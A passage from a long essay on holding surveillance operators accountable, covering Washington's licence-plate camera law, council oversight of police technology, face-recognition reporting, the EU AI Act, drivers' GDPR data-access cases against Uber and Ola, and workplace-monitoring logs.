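The prospect of publication nevertheless restrained some police forces. Gaitán, in *WA cities reconsider Flock traffic cameras*, reports that Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County switched off their cameras or delayed installing them, and that the November ruling added to officials' unease. Redmond's council later cancelled its contract, and all 24 cameras had been removed by November 2026, according to Wixey (2026) in *City of Redmond removes all Flock cameras*. Fear of immigration searches also influenced these decisions, so the ruling's own effect is uncertain.

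In March 2026, Washington's legislature passed the Driver Privacy Act (*Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002*, 2026), which closes license plate data to public requests but leaves open "audit trail data", the records of who used the system, when and how. Agencies must partly redact plates and other identifiers in those records. According to Government Technology, the law also lets agencies keep plate data for only 21 days and bans its use for immigration enforcement. Deliberately sharing the data illegally is a crime, and people harmed by a breach can sue.

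Reciprocal monitoring helped produce this law. University of Washington researchers had documented outside access to the state's networks, and the bill's sponsor cited their report as a major reason for the bill, according to Diamond's *Lawmakers move to regulate license plate cameras* (2026). The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) reports that Flock's audits conflicted with other documents, so independent researchers could not determine who had access.

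Earlier requests remain in dispute. In *Closing the Blinds*, MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments, interprets the law as covering requests already pending. A Skagit County judge has since ruled that Sedro-Woolley and Stanwood must still fulfill earlier requests (Cascadia Daily News, *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*). Everett paid $25,000 to settle its records case (Peterson, 2026, *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K*).

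Washington's arrangement is close to the one Schneier wanted, but it leaves out the person under surveillance. Drivers can read a log of searches but may not recognise their own plates in it. Agencies could show every search for a car to drivers who prove they own it, after a delay to protect open investigations. Minnesota gave Michael Khalili, the Minneapolis observer, a similar record on request.

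### Votes and published policies

Some American cities require their council to approve surveillance technology before the police use it. Berkeley, California, has had such an ordinance since 2018. Its police still found in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched the city's licence plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). The board also describes Mountain View, California, where a statewide search setting that the city had not knowingly chosen was active on 29 of its 30 cameras. More than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut the cameras down in February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

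A software setting may override a policy that a council has approved, so councils need to see the system's sharing settings and the log of changes to them, as well as its searches. In Pflugerville, Texas, the authorities covered their cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had access.

Approval works better as a check when it expires. Austin's council had listed the permitted reasons for licence plate searches when it reauthorised the programme. According to the Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program*, more than 20% of searches in one quarter of 2025 had neither a case number nor a reason from that list, up from 11% and 16% in the last two quarters of 2024. So the list had not restrained officers. But the programme was up for renewal, and the city withdrew the renewal proposal after public opposition.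 The cameras' authorisation lapsed in June 2025.

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, gives the council no such vote. The police must publish a policy for each surveillance technology and invite comments before using a new one, and the city's Department of Investigation audits compliance every year. In its first report, in 2022, the department found the policies too general to audit properly. New Yorkers have learned from the act which tools their police own, but there is little evidence that it stopped the police from using any of them.

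### Published results and the EU's rules

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more about its face recognition than most forces do. For each deployment of its live cameras, it gives the place, the size of the watchlist, and the number of alerts and arrests. Its report for the year to September 2025 lists about 3.1 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, or roughly one for every 315,000 faces. The invented error rate in the Edmonton example would predict far more false alerts.

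The report also shows that eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but without the figures nobody outside the force could have asked whether the system was biased. The figures don't count people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Publishing them has not restrained the force, which announced in 2025 that it would more than double its weekly deployments. If the technology makes few errors, publishing the error figures mainly strengthens the case for using it.

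The European Union's AI Act would require records closer to those missing from Lipps's case. Remote facial recognition systems must log when someone uses them, the database searched, the image that produced a match and the people who verified it. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police. Police who use these systems to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, and must report that use to regulators every year.

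Most of these duties do not apply yet, so they cannot have restrained anyone. The ban on live face recognition, with its exceptions, has applied since February 2025. The rules for other high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. Police will register their systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see. Once the rules apply, a regulator could find out that detectives had searched with the photograph on a fake ID, but the woman in jail would still need a lawyer to ask for the log.

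## Monitoring the companies that monitor

Uber's software tracks its drivers' trips and passenger ratings. Between 2018 and 2022, it also cut off some drivers' accounts without anyone reviewing the case, according to the Dutch data protection authority. A company can therefore hold as much power over a worker as an officer holds over a driver at a traffic stop, and the five premises apply to it too. Companies usually meet the first premise, because software that scores people has to store the scores. The second premise is harder to meet, because the public records laws that exposed Flock's search logs mostly cover government bodies.

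Europeans can get some company records through the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, and ask why it uses the data and who receives it. The company normally has a month to reply. People can also ask for data they supplied in a form that other software can read. Except in certain cases, the law forbids companies from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as ending their work. The company must explain the logic involved in any such decision, and people can usually ask for a human to review the permitted ones. California gives employees and customers some similar rights, but the United States has no general federal law of this kind.

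### The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in the Dutch courts. Most were British members of the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported them. Four drivers wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In a second case, six drivers asked Uber for their data and for an explanation of how it matched drivers with passengers, set prices and averaged ratings. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated rides.

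The drivers had only partial success at first. In 2021 the district court ordered both companies to hand over more data but let Uber blur where trips began and ended, to protect passengers. The union complained in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* that drivers had to show software had made a decision about them before they could demand an explanation. That is hard to show without seeing the company's records. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court also accepted that Uber's staff had been properly involved in closing the accounts, because two employees had to agree on each case.

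In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team were then supposed to investigate. The judges found that Uber had not shown how the staff influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers, or that anyone had contacted those drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. One interview was enough to make human involvement plausible, so a company could meet this test with little effort.

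Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court answered that the exception Uber relied on limits the right to a copy of personal data but does not remove the right to know about automated decisions. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights, in enough detail for drivers to challenge them. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court gave Uber a month to comply in the data case and ruled that a PDF is not machine-readable.

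Uber then gave two of the drivers only more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber had not complied and owed them €584,000, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge suggested that Uber might be holding information back to avoid revealing its business and revenue model. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so Uber had gone 146 days without complying. A full year would have cost it about €1.5 million, roughly 0.003% of its 2025 turnover.

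The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right in February 2025, when it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure that software actually applied to their data. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. A company that claims trade secrecy can no longer decide for itself what to withhold. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. But a customer who disagrees with a company still has to bring a case.

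### What drivers could see together

Even from a complete reply, a driver would learn little about whether Uber's system is fair. Uber used to take a fixed share of each British fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. A driver whose income falls can't tell whether the cause is the new system, a bad month or where they chose to drive.

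In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the replies to data access requests from 258 British Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange made the requests on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, so the researchers had to build software to join them up. They also recalculated hourly pay to include time spent waiting for a job, which a British employment tribunal had counted as work but Uber leaves out.

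In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median cut rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Passengers paid more, while most drivers earned less per hour after inflation and spent more time waiting. Uber says its percentage has stayed relatively flat.

Pooling drivers' pay data can reveal a change that one driver could not notice. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pricing change lowers hourly pay by 5% on average, while individual drivers' pay also moves up or down by about 20% for unrelated reasons. Across 258 drivers, those unrelated movements would average out to only about 1.2%, so the 5% fall would stand out clearly.

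The drivers who pooled their data volunteered through a group that campaigns against Uber, and those who had lost money had more reason to join. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes in the London market may explain part of the fall in pay. The finding about Uber's cut is firmer because it depends on how each fare was split, not on how busy the drivers were.

### Complaints, fines and a collective lawsuit

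Regulators can act for people who never made a request. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It led to a €10 million fine in 2023, partly because drivers had difficulty using their data rights, and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber a further €825 million for letting software cut off drivers' accounts (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

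The penalty of €4,000 a day would take about 565 years to add up to Uber's $966 million fine. Uber has also stopped the practice, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But six years had passed since the complaint, and the fine goes to the state, not to the drivers. Uber denies that software ever made a permanent deactivation decision and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine may shrink, because close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines has been annulled by courts or is being challenged by companies.

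Drivers who want compensation have to sue. In September 2026 WIE International, an offshoot of Worker Info Exchange, filed a claim in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in seven countries, arguing that Uber's automated pay and job allocation are unlawful. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a public extract from the summons, estimates their losses from data obtained through access requests. Among the Dutch drivers in the data, 48% earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In Britain the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. Consultants working for the claimants produced these figures, which are provisional. Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour.

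Collective access therefore works much better than individual access, but it needs an organisation with money. According to Litigation Finance Insider, a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the Amsterdam claim. Funders normally take a share of any award.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Council of the EU, 2024) should make this less dependent on lawsuits. Platforms such as Uber will have to explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to both individual workers and their representatives, and a human will have to make any decision to end someone's work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Meanwhile, the European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR's limits on automated decisions to let a company rely on software alone even where a human could have decided.

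### A log of every look

An access request shows what a company held on the day it replied, and by then a manager may have used the data many times. Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2023), in *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design*, propose showing employees each use of their data as it happens. They take the idea from Brin and call it inverse transparency. It resembles a proposal by Karellen, a reader of Schneier's, that drivers should see every search an officer makes.

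Suppose a manager uses a program that shows at what hours each software developer submits work. The system has three parts:

1. A monitor inside the program notes who ran which analysis, when and about whom.
2. A separate store, the safekeeper, keeps these entries and protects them from tampering.
3. A display shows each developer the entries that concern them.

The new design also hides charts until the manager clicks to see one, so each log entry records a deliberate choice. Many such tools load a page of charts as soon as they open. With that layout, the log would list data the manager never looked at as viewed, and a manager who did intrude could dismiss it as an accident.

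Twelve computer science students built three tools of this kind and the logging system without serious technical trouble. Fifteen students then used the tools for three months while working in four software teams. The four team leads analysed the data, and the other eleven students could see in the log when they did so. Ten of the eleven thought the log would deter misuse. Two of the leads said they had looked at the data less often because of it, one said it had barely affected them, and one said it had made no difference. All fifteen said they would want access to such a log at work. However, one developer did not trust the log to be correct and wrote that it made the monitoring impossible to forget.

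Every team in the study had a log, so the only evidence that the log restrained anyone is what two students said about themselves. No participant could lose a job, and no team lead had a motive to misuse the data. Zieglmeier and Pretschner acknowledge that real employees may be too afraid to complain, and that people may stop reading a repetitive log. They suggest that a works council, a body elected by employees, could take up complaints. They also noticed that developers might feel freer to build intrusive analyses because employees could see when the analyses were used. If employers reasoned the same way, the log would increase surveillance, and the arrangement would not satisfy the fifth premise.

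### Workers behind a curtain

Being watched can also lead people to hide what they do, even when what they do is useful. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in China, using observers who worked on the production lines. Workers followed official procedures when managers were watching but otherwise used faster methods of their own. In a later experiment, Bernstein used a curtain to shield some workers from managers' view, and output rose by 10% to 15%, according to LAist.

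Managers who watched the open lines therefore saw how workers behaved when managers were watching. A record can be complete and still mislead its reader, which weakens the third premise. But the experiment measured output in one factory and doesn't show that people generally behave better unobserved. Hiding a faster way to assemble a phone harms nobody, but an officer who mutes a microphone may be hiding abuse. For police cameras, the experiment mainly strengthens the economist Andrea Prat's case for judging results as well as conduct. Managers under inverse transparency could also hide their inquiries, for example by asking a colleague about an employee instead of opening the program.

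Giving workers more data doesn't necessarily give them more power either. In *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, Li and Bernstein (2022) ran an experiment at a service company that let employees see their work group's daily performance figures, which only supervisors had seen before. Strictly unproductive time fell by 11% relative to the comparison group. The figures were about the workers, so sharing them put pressure on the workers and none on the supervisors.

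### Companies that supply the police

When a company sells surveillance tools to the police, the people under surveillance have no contract with it and may not know its name. Axon would not say whose software matched faces in Edmonton, and Polis Solutions would not tell researchers how it scored officers. Contracts can add to the secrecy. In 2012 the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, promised the FBI that it would seek to have a criminal case dismissed, if the FBI asked, rather than disclose information about its phone-tracking equipment.

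Trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse testing, because a tester needs the software's output, not its code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition this way. Companies submit finished programs, and the institute runs them on its own pictures and publishes the error rates. Those tests are voluntary, though, and don't measure how a product performs on a particular police department's blurred night-time footage.

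Heydari and colleagues recommend independent testing of the benefits that Truleo claims for its software. A police department is best placed to insist on this because it can refuse to buy. Its contract could let outside researchers run the tests, publish the results without the company's approval, and repeat the tests after each major update. The contract could also require the company to hand over its logs if a court or civilian investigator asks. But a department that likes a product has little reason to demand a test that might embarrass both it and the company, so it would be better for a city council to make these terms a condition of funding.

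### Home cameras as a source of police footage

Amazon's Ring sells doorbells and cameras that film neighbours and passers-by as well as their owners' front doors, and it stores the video for customers who pay. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) covered a planned partnership that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners near an incident for footage. Owners could have refused, but the people filmed would have had no say. Police would have gained access to footage from a network of cameras without buying them or asking a council to approve them.

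The plan lasted about four months. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl commercial in which neighbours' cameras used AI to find a lost dog. Many viewers saw that the same system could look for people. Ring then ended the partnership, as Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) recounts, although the company said the work would have taken more time and resources than expected. Flock's stricter audit rules in August also followed a public backlash, according to the Associated Press's *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* (2026).

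Customers can penalize Ring by taking down their cameras, a sanction that people stopped by the police lack. *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (Kenney, 2026) describes some who have done so. But customers can react only to what they find out about. The advertisement showed them something they would not otherwise have seen, but they could not see what happened inside the company. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, accused Ring of letting staff watch customers' private videos. It alleged that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms, and stopped only after a colleague noticed. A log of the kind Zieglmeier and Pretschner designed would have let those customers see that their videos were being viewed.

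Home cameras could also help people with complaints against the police, as a security camera helped Najee Rivera, but Ring's request tools serve the police. A company that lets police ask a whole neighbourhood for video could let defence lawyers and civilian investigators do the same, with the same right for owners to refuse.
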